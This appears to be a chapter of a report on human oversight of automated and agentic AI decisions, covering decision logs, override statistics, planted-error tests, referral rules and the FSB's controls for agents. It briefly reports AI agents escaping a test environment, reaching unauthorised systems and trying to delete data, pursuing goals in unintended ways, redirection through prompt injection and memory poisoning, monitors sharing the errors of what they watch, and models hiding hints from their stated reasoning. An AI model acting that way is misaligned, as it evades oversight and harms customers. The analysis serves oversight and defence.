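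Devin (2026), an independent AI governance practitioner, argues in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* that a bare approval shouldn't count as evidence that anyone tested an output before relying on it. Devin wants firms to be able to reconstruct what the reviewer checked, accepted and rejected. The standard is whether the evidence available at the time justified relying on the output. This is fairer to reviewers than asking whether the decision turned out well, because a careful employee will sometimes approve a borrower who later defaults.

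### The fields of a decision log

Suppose Smith is the employee who confirmed the refusal of the £8,000 loan. Besides the inputs, the model version and the score, the bank's log could contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for the loan | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Bank statements opened 13:50, applicant's letter opened 13:54, score and main factors shown 13:58 | Which evidence Smith had, and in what order |
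| Time spent | 12 minutes, no other case open | Whether Smith had time to read it |
| Judgment before seeing the output | 13:57: "Approve. Letter explains the gap in earnings." | Smith's own view, before the score could influence it |
| Action | 14:02: refusal confirmed | Whether Smith agreed, overrode the model or referred the case |
| Reasons | "I had overlooked £400 a month going to another lender. She can't afford both loans." | Facts that somebody else can check |
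| Authority | May approve loans up to £10,000 below the cut-off, under a delegation dated 3 March | Whether Smith could have decided otherwise |

Smith changed from approval to refusal after seeing the score, but gave a reason that refers to a payment an auditor can find in the statements. If Smith had written only "agree with score", deference would be the more likely explanation for the change. The early judgment is therefore useful as evidence, even though experiments haven't found that committing to an answer first makes reviewers more accurate.

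Recorded times, like viewing records, are more useful for showing that a review wasn't real than for proving that it was, because a file may stay open for 12 minutes while the employee is on the telephone.

Written authority can also mislead if reviewers are afraid to use it. The EDPS's guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) observes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises the remedy as authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions". A bank could check for this by recording what happened after each override. If managers reversed nine of Smith's last ten overrides without giving reasons, the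 delegation of 3 March gave Smith very little authority in practice.

The review form can make reviewers more likely to agree with the system. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. Asking for one specific sentence in both cases removes most of that difference.

The timing of the entry also matters because a reason that Smith writes after the applicant complains may be a reconstruction. MSP Advisory, another respondent to the FSB's consultation, proposed a test for documenting high-stakes AI uses that also suits single decisions. Under this test, records should be contemporaneous, attributable and tamper-evident, and an independent examiner should be able to work out what happened from them without help from the decision-makers.

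MSP Advisory would treat a language model's account of its own reasoning as "unverified self-report", because the model may describe one set of steps and follow another. Keeping that account in the log is still useful because it shows what explanation the reviewer read, but it doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of what timing data can reveal comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna would cover for it. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse many claims at once. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

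At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. A log containing only the doctor's name and the time of approval would have looked complete, because a doctor had signed off on the refusals.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can hide a lot of variation. The doctors could have spent ten minutes on each of 500 difficult claims, but that would have left about 0.2 seconds for each of the others, too little time to examine a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 claims took about ten seconds, which is roughly the same speed.

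Cigna replied that PxDx was simple technology for matching codes and not AI. The company said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the process helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, but a denied claim could still leave the patient with the bill.

This defence is partly reasonable. If a plan never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis, a doctor learns little by reading each patient's history. But in that case the insurer refused the claim under a rule, and an accurate log would identify the rule, the person who approved it and the evidence for it. Recording the refusal as a doctor's individual decision gives the patient and any later investigator a false account.

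Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and that the software had effectively made the decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna's use of PxDx conflicted with the wording of the plans. At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true, so it did not decide what the doctors had actually done.

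### What supervisors want organisations to measure

Supervisors have started to ask for evidence of how well reviews are done, as well as evidence that they happened. In its June draft, the FSB advised firms to track overrides. For AI agents, it also advised them to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which may be rubber-stamping, or override an agent in ways that suggest it is persistently pursuing the wrong thing.

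OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners, describes assurance as evidence that controls on AI "continue to operate effectively". The components of assurance it lists include testing, auditability and internal audit. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the American model risk guidance leaves out. It gives examiners considerations to weigh and does not prescribe fields that every bank must log.

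The EDPS is more sceptical. In its 2025 guidance, it says that organisations should treat a system as if it were operating by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. A log of their agreement with the ratings couldn't have shown whether they had reached the same conclusions independently.

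EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this scepticism into measurements. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, and says it isn't a formal test of legal compliance. Its suggestions include:

- recording and analysing every override;
- setting indicators such as the error-detection rate and override frequency, and reporting them to management;
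- auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the sample;
- planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system;
- limiting the number of cases per shift.

The checklist also covers agreement between reviewers. Suppose Smith and a colleague assess the same 100 applications and agree on 95. That is reassuring if they worked independently and hadn't seen the model's scores. If both saw the scores first, they may have agreed because they followed the model.

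The EDPS also advises organisations to reassess their oversight whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. A bank should therefore separate its review statistics by model version. A reviewer who reliably caught mistakes in version 4.1 may miss the mistakes that version 4.3 makes.

The 10% sample is convenient, but an audit's usefulness depends more on the number of cases than on the percentage. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, auditing 10% of 10,000 decisions should find about 50 of its errors. In a small agency with 400 decisions, the same percentage gives 40 cases and perhaps two errors, too few to judge anyone's performance.

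### Two teams with the same override rate

Override frequency is the easiest of these indicators to collect, but DLA Piper notes that a rate near zero can be a good or a bad sign. A rate in the middle of the range is just as ambiguous.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Errors make up *e* of the cases, so caught errors make up *ec*. Correct outputs make up 1 − *e*, so false overrides make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives:

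override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Consider two invented teams, each reviewing 10,000 applications from a model that is wrong 5% of the time:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *c* | 60% | 20% |
| False-override rate, *f* | 1% | 3.1% |
| Model errors caught, out of 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overturned, out of 9,500 | 95 | about 295 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | about 3.95% |
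| Wrong decisions left after review | 295 | about 695 |

Team A removes about two-fifths of the errors, while Team B leaves the bank with more than the 500 errors it would have had without review. The teams look the same on a manager's dashboard. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 5% error rate, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-override rate. Team A's catch rate is 60 times as high as its false-override rate, and Team B's is only about six times as high.

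Changes in the override rate over time can also mislead. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, Team A's override rate drops to about 2.2%, even though its reviewers are as careful as before. A manager who sees only the override rate might accuse them of rubber-stamping.

Re-examining a sample of overrides would reveal part of the difference. About 76% of Team A's overrides are right, compared with about 25% of Team B's. But the errors reviewers missed are among the cases they agreed with, so the bank would also need to re-examine some of those. About 2% of Team A's agreements are wrong, compared with 4% of Team B's. To detect that difference with any confidence, an auditor would have to read hundreds of files and have a reliable way to determine the right answer for each.

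### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate more cheaply by planting errors. The bank could take old applications with well-established answers, change the model's output in some of them, and mix them into Smith's normal queue. One altered output might treat a regular salary as irregular, and another might overlook a second loan. Smith should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The software must stop any test decision from reaching a real applicant.

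Suppose Smith's team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 39% to 78%. A true rate of 20% is therefore implausible, so even this small test could expose a team like Team B. But the interval includes rates below 50%, so the result doesn't support a promise to the board that reviewers catch at least half of all errors.

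The interval narrows slowly as the test grows. With the same 60% result, the bank would get:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 90 | 54 | 50% to 70% |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% |

A firm therefore needs about 90 planted errors for a margin of about ten percentage points either way, and about 370 for a margin of five. It could spread the larger test over a year, at 31 errors a month, if the model and the team stay much the same. To find 370 natural errors at a 5% error rate, it would have to re-examine about 7,400 ordinary cases.

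These figures are valid only if the results are independent. If ten reviewers share the 370 files and two of them miss nearly everything, the uncertainty is larger than these figures indicate, and the average is a poor guide to any one reviewer's performance. To assess Smith, the bank would need to plant enough errors in the files Smith reviews.

The test is also useful only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. A team might catch 95% of obvious errors, such as an income of £0 for someone with a monthly salary, and still miss the subtler ones the model makes. The bank should base its planted errors on past complaints, successful appeals and known faults. It should also include files in which the model is right, because the false-override rate matters as much as the catch rate. In 500 such files, Team A would wrongly override about five and Team B about 15 or 16.

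The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where this doesn't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. Hospitals have to be particularly careful, because false scans take up time that radiologists could spend on waiting patients. A hospital could run the test in a separate session, but radiologists who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

### What better records cost

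A detailed log is another store of sensitive information. If the bank copies the applicant's statements into the log, her data exists in two places and more employees can see it. A safer log would instead store a reference to the exact version of each document, and the bank would keep the document for at least as long as the log. Reviewers' notes need protection too, since a sentence about a gap in earnings may reveal an illness.

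The EDPS suggests hiding sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. This could stop Smith from seeing an applicant's nationality, for example. But the auditors may need that information to check whether the bank refuses one group more often than others, so the bank would have to keep it separately and restrict access. The log should also record which fields were hidden, or an investigator may blame Smith for ignoring information he was never shown.

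The same log also records Smith's working day. Data protection law covers employees as well as customers, and in Germany a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor performance. There is also a practical reason for restraint, since reviewers who are disciplined for each missed error will protect themselves by referring every doubtful case upwards. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system instead of "scapegoating". For most purposes, a bank can report results by team and use individual results only for training, unless someone's record is exceptionally bad.

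Storing logs usually costs little. If a bank makes a million decisions a year and each log entry takes up two kilobytes, the total is two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Screen recordings take up far more space. Twelve minutes of video per decision, at five megabytes a minute, is 60 megabytes, or 60 terabytes a year for all million decisions. The recordings would also capture far more about customers and staff than an auditor needs.

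Reviewers' time costs much more than storing the records. Writing a reason for each of a million decisions, at thirty seconds each, would take over 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees. Devin proposes a lighter burden for large volumes of less serious decisions. The firm would keep evidence about the system as a whole, such as its approved rules, thresholds and exceptions, and would be able to reconstruct a sample of cases and any that someone challenges. This suits low-value claims better than loan refusals. A firm can't use it to show that a person reviewed every case, which it may have to prove under UK or EU data protection law.

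Lawyers may worry most about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A seeded-error test with a 60% catch rate would show a claimant's lawyer that the bank knew its reviewers missed about two errors in five. A firm that skips the test to avoid creating this evidence also takes a risk, because the claimant can then argue that it called review a safeguard without ever checking that it worked. Devin adds that a firm without records still has to reconstruct its decisions when someone challenges them, "at a time and on terms it does not control". A poor result does the most damage when the firm has done nothing about it, so the bank should record what it changed after the test.

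Finally, reviewers learn what the organisation measures and can satisfy it without reviewing the case. If the bank requires at least three minutes per case, Smith can open a file and answer emails until the time is up. If it requires a written reason, Smith can paste the same sentence into every file or ask a language model to write a different one each time. Checking some reasons against the underlying documents would catch the crudest examples, but a language model given the file can write a reason that fits it.

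Planted errors are harder to game because Smith doesn't know which files contain them. But rewarding only the errors caught would be a mistake, because a reviewer could earn the full bonus by overriding every output. The bank would have to deduct something for each correct output that Smith overturned, and replace the test files often enough that nobody learns to recognise them.

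## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can review?

Planted errors can show how often Smith catches a mistake in a finished loan decision. But an AI agent carries out many linked actions, so Smith may never have a single decision to check. People can still oversee an agent by limiting what it can do and requiring approval for a small share of its actions, but this works only if that share includes the harmful ones.

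### Harm before the decision

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an agent and gives it the job of processing loan applications. When the woman applies for £8,000, the agent takes these steps:

| Time | The agent's action | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Opens her payslips and bank statements | Nothing to reverse |
| 09:00:06 | Records that they name different employers | Yes, if somebody notices |
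| 09:00:09 | Suspends her credit card as a fraud precaution | Yes, but not the payments declined in the meantime |
| 09:00:14 | Emails her employer to ask about her pay | No |
| 09:00:31 | Drafts a refusal and puts it in Smith's queue | Yes |

Smith opens the file, sees that the applicant's employer simply uses an outside payroll company, and rejects the refusal at 14:02. By then a garage has declined the applicant's card, and her employer knows that she wants a loan. Smith reviewed the refusal properly but had no say in the two actions that harmed the applicant.

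The bank may also have a legal problem if suspending a card can count as a significant decision under data protection law, as freezing an account can. It would then have made one decision with meaningful human involvement and another with none in the same application.

In its June draft, the FSB warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Staff might not know that an agent had strayed from the firm's intentions, or might not be able to step in quickly enough. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* adds that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, each of which could go wrong.

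Small error rates add up over that many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, about 26% of its 300-step tasks will contain at least one error. Many of those errors will be harmless, and the agent may correct some itself. But a reviewer who sees only the final step is unlikely to find the rest.

### Which 1% to refer

Suppose the bank's agents take 200,000 actions a day. If people spent 30 seconds approving each one, they would need about 1,667 hours a day, the work of about 240 employees with seven productive hours each. If the agents referred only 1% of their actions for approval, the work would take about 17 hours a day, which three employees could manage.

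*全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large international bank's agentic system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were over 20% lower than a year earlier. Most signals presumably lead to no action and need no approval, but people couldn't monitor this many by hand.

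Thirty seconds is probably too short for a real review of an agent's action. To judge the card suspension, Smith would have to read the payslips and the steps that led to it. If each referral took 12 minutes, as Smith's review of the original loan did, 2,000 referrals would take 400 hours and need 57 employees.

Which actions are referred matters even more than how many. Suppose 200 of the day's 200,000 actions are harmful. A random 1% sample would include about two of them. A good referral rule might pick out 180, along with 1,820 harmless actions. If reviewers then caught 60% of the harmful actions they saw, they would stop 108, and 92 would go ahead. Reviewers would also see about ten harmless actions for every harmful one, which could teach them to expect false alarms.

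The referral rule has to cover linked actions as a group. If only payments above £1,000 need approval, an agent can make 20 payments of £900 and move £18,000 without approval. It might do this without trying to evade the limit, for example when paying an invoice in instalments. A limit on the daily total would catch this.

The referral also has to come before the first step that the bank can't undo. In the woman's case, a checkpoint before the refusal letter was too late because the bank had already suspended her card. An earlier checkpoint would have let Smith correct the misunderstanding about her employer before the bank acted on it.

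Finally, the bank has to plan for surges. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 2,000 referrals at 30 seconds each would occupy one reviewer for about 42 minutes of every hour. But a fault that affects every copy of an agent might produce 1,000 referrals in ten minutes, which is more than eight hours of work for one person. If the software lets actions go ahead when nobody answers in time, the safeguard will fail during the emergencies it was meant for. Unanswered requests should expire, and the agents should stop taking new cases once the queue gets too long.

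### The FSB's controls for agents

Besides human-in-command oversight, the FSB's June draft listed more specific controls for agents, which might apply to the loan agent like this:

| Control in the June draft | Possible use for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Prohibited actions, and human approval for high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope | It may never contact an employer, and Smith must approve a card suspension |
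| Approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value | Two employees must approve any loan above £5,000 |
| Restricted access to payment systems | The agent prepares a transfer, and an employee sends it |
| Limits on access to data, other systems and other agents until the firm is confident that the agent is safe | For its first few months the agent can read files but can't change them |
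| A documented identifier for each agent | The log shows "loan-agent-07" instead of an employee's name |

The other records depend on the identifier. If the agent works through Smith's account, the entry "approved by J. Smith, 14:02" no longer even shows that a person pressed a button. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, and called this foundational to other preventive controls.

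The FSB also suggested that firms document an agent's key intermediate steps. The record could include the agent's reasoning for each decision it made by itself, the data and tools it accessed, the final outcome and how the agent interpreted success. FINRA similarly suggested that brokers keep detailed activity logs for agents.

Records of tool access can reveal a problem before the agent produces a bad result. A loan agent should normally open one applicant's records for each case. If it opens forty, somebody should investigate, even if the letter it drafts is correct. The FSB calls this kind of expansion "scope creep".

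The record of how the agent interpreted success matters because an agent can reach its goal in an unacceptable way. If the bank tells the agent to clear a backlog of applications, it might count every closed file as a success and close difficult applications by refusing them. A dashboard that shows only the size of the backlog would make this look like good performance.

The final version was published in October. According to 葉, it introduced the idea of "least agency", under which a firm gives an agent only the powers and access it needs for its assigned task. It also contains a warning, quoted by The Express Tribune, that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

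Tests and incidents support strict limits on agents' access. In a case study from the final report, described by DIGIT, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune.

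A written instruction not to do something is a weak limit, because an outsider might redirect a loan agent by hiding text in an uploaded payslip, a technique called prompt injection. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* also describes memory poisoning, in which someone plants malicious data in the material an agent retrieves, which affects the agent's behaviour over time. A list of controls from LatticeFlow AI, a software vendor, recommends enforcing access limits through authentication and authorisation "rather than instructions". If the loan agent has no login for the card system, hidden text in a payslip can't make it suspend a card through that system.

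### Securities regulators, Singapore and the United States

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026, which GFMA (2026) cited in its response to the FSB. Such a toolkit helps supervisors examine firms but doesn't itself impose duties on brokers.

EU rules for algorithmic trading require rapid alerts and automatic shutdowns, which already give securities supervisors a model for overseeing software that acts faster than people can review it. At the average rate of Knight Capital's losses during its 2012 trading failure, every 30 seconds spent reading an alert would have cost about $5 million.

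This model only partly suits agents. A trading order has a price and a size, so a firm can set numerical limits on it. It is much harder to write a numerical limit that blocks an improper email to an employer but allows a proper one. For actions like that, the firm will probably have to forbid the whole category or have a person review every case.

Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime framework covers what an agent is authorised to do, what should trigger human oversight and what firms should record. "Runtime" means when the software is operating, as opposed to being designed or tested. Runtime safeguards matter for agents because they make many of their plans after launch. A validator can test a credit model on last year's applicants, but can't review a plan that an agent hasn't made yet.

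A runtime control for the loan agent could work in three steps. When the agent asks to suspend the woman's card, separate software checks whether the agent has the authority to do so. If a suspension is on the list of triggers, the software pauses the request and sends it to Smith. It then records the request, the rule that triggered the pause and Smith's answer, which form the decision log for that action.

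The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to consult on AI agents in 2027, which could give banks more specific expectations before its guidelines on life cycle controls take effect in October 2028.

American banks have less guidance on agents, because their regulators left agents out of the 2026 model risk guidance and only planned to ask for information about them. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that she was working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking, including with AI. She also argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. The OCC framework for bank examiners covers agents but doesn't specify which actions need approval.

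Bowman also chairs the FSB committee that GFMA addressed in its response on the sound practices. American officials have therefore helped produce a detailed international list of controls for agents but have left agents out of their own model guidance. A bank could reasonably use the FSB's list in the meantime.

Less oversight for low-risk AI makes sense, but an agent's risk depends on what it can access as well as its purpose. Software that summarises meetings can do little harm if it only writes text. If it can also send emails and open customer files, a mistake in a summary could lead to a data breach.

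### Hospitals and government

The main rules on AI in hospitals and government are much less specific about agents than the FSB's list. Most were designed for software that produces one output for a person to check.

The FDA's independent-review test concerns software that gives a doctor a recommendation. An agent might recommend an antibiotic, order a kidney test, book a follow-up appointment and message the patient. The doctor can review the recommendation, but the FDA's test doesn't establish which of the other three actions need approval. Similarly, NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes requires a clinician to check the draft note, but if the software also sends a referral, the referral needs a separate check.

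A pilot in Utah shows one way to move from approving every action to approving very few. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for some long-term medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software would renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

This is more evidence than most organisations collect before they remove a reviewer, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. The count should also start again when the company makes a major change to the software, because the first 250 cases tested a different version.

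In government, the 2023 text of Canada's directive suits agents fairly well at the two highest impact levels, where it requires human intervention points before the final decision. For an agent that investigates benefit claims, one such point could come before it contacts a claimant's former employer. The directive does not require these points at the lower levels, although an agent there could do the same damage by writing to the wrong person.

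The "principal basis" test in the US government's memorandum M-25-21 fits agents less well. An agent may produce forty intermediate outputs before it recommends suspending a payment, and an agency could argue that none of them was by itself a principal basis for the decision. Judging the whole sequence as one output would be safer.

Some of the more specific guidance isn't written for either sector. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a general governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit agents' powers in advance and to define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. A hospital or ministry could adopt both measures, but the framework is voluntary.

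The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and Controls for Multi‑Agent Systems* (2026) concerns agents that work across organisational boundaries. It is an analytical framework that presents its authors' conclusions, not instructions to Australian agencies. The problem it addresses could become common in healthcare. For example, a hospital's agent might ask an insurer's agent to approve a scan, then send the patient's entire record when the insurer's agent asks for more evidence. If each organisation logs only its own agent's actions, neither reviewer sees the whole exchange, and both agents may appear to have followed their instructions. The two organisations would need a shared case number and an agreement about which log entries to exchange.

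### AI that monitors AI

The FSB's draft accepted that monitoring may have to be continuous or performed by AI. A major advantage of monitoring software is that it can examine every action. In the example with 200,000 actions a day, reviewers see only 2,000. Software can also stop an action within a second and choose which 2,000 to send to reviewers.

But a second AI system may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), compared the answers of hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

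Suppose one monitor misses 20 of the day's 200 harmful actions. If a second monitor also misses 10% and its errors are independent of the first's, about two harmful actions will get past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of the 20 that the first one missed, ten will get through, which is five times as many as a bank would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

In the case of the woman's payslips, a monitor built on the same language model as the loan agent and given the same documents would probably find the same mismatch between employers and approve the card suspension. Hidden text that redirected the agent might also redirect the monitor.

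The bank can reduce this risk by giving the monitor different evidence, such as a list of known payroll companies. It can also use simple rules where they are good enough. For example, a program could stop any agent after it opens three customers' files for one application. The program only counts files, so it can't make a mistake by misreading a payslip.

Checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed works badly for rare errors. If 20 harmful actions remain among 198,000 allowed actions, a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of containing one. Planting errors is much more efficient, as it is with human reviewers. The bank could send the monitor 100 simulated harmful actions a day and see how many it stops, as long as none of them could affect a real customer.

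The monitor should also give more weight to logs of an agent's tool use and data access than to the agent's explanation, because the logs are better evidence of what happened. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better or worse, but a firm can't assume that an agent's explanation is complete. The firm should still keep the agent's stated reasoning, because it may show an investigator where to look.

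The FSB expects financial institutions and individuals to "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring. Monitoring software can't compensate the woman for a declined payment, and a regulator can't fine it. Someone at the bank needs the power to change the agent's limits and a personal reason to spend money on doing so. Otherwise the bank could blame the monitor's supplier, which could in turn blame the agent's supplier.

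It would be unfair to blame a manager for 200,000 actions a day that no person could have reviewed. Ben Green's objection to oversight policies also applies, since naming a manager might protect the supplier more than the customer. Accountability is easier to justify if the manager decides which systems the agent can reach, how many actions it refers to a person and when to switch it off.

The power to switch the agent off may be hard to use in practice. If the bank has three reviewers and the agent's actions would take 240 employees to approve, the staff can't take over all its work. The manager will be under pressure to leave a faulty agent running, because stopping it would stop the bank from lending. The bank could prepare for a staged shutdown, which the FSB's kill switch allows, by rehearsing a reduced service. The agent would continue to gather documents, employees would handle urgent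 applications, and no card would be suspended without a person's approval.
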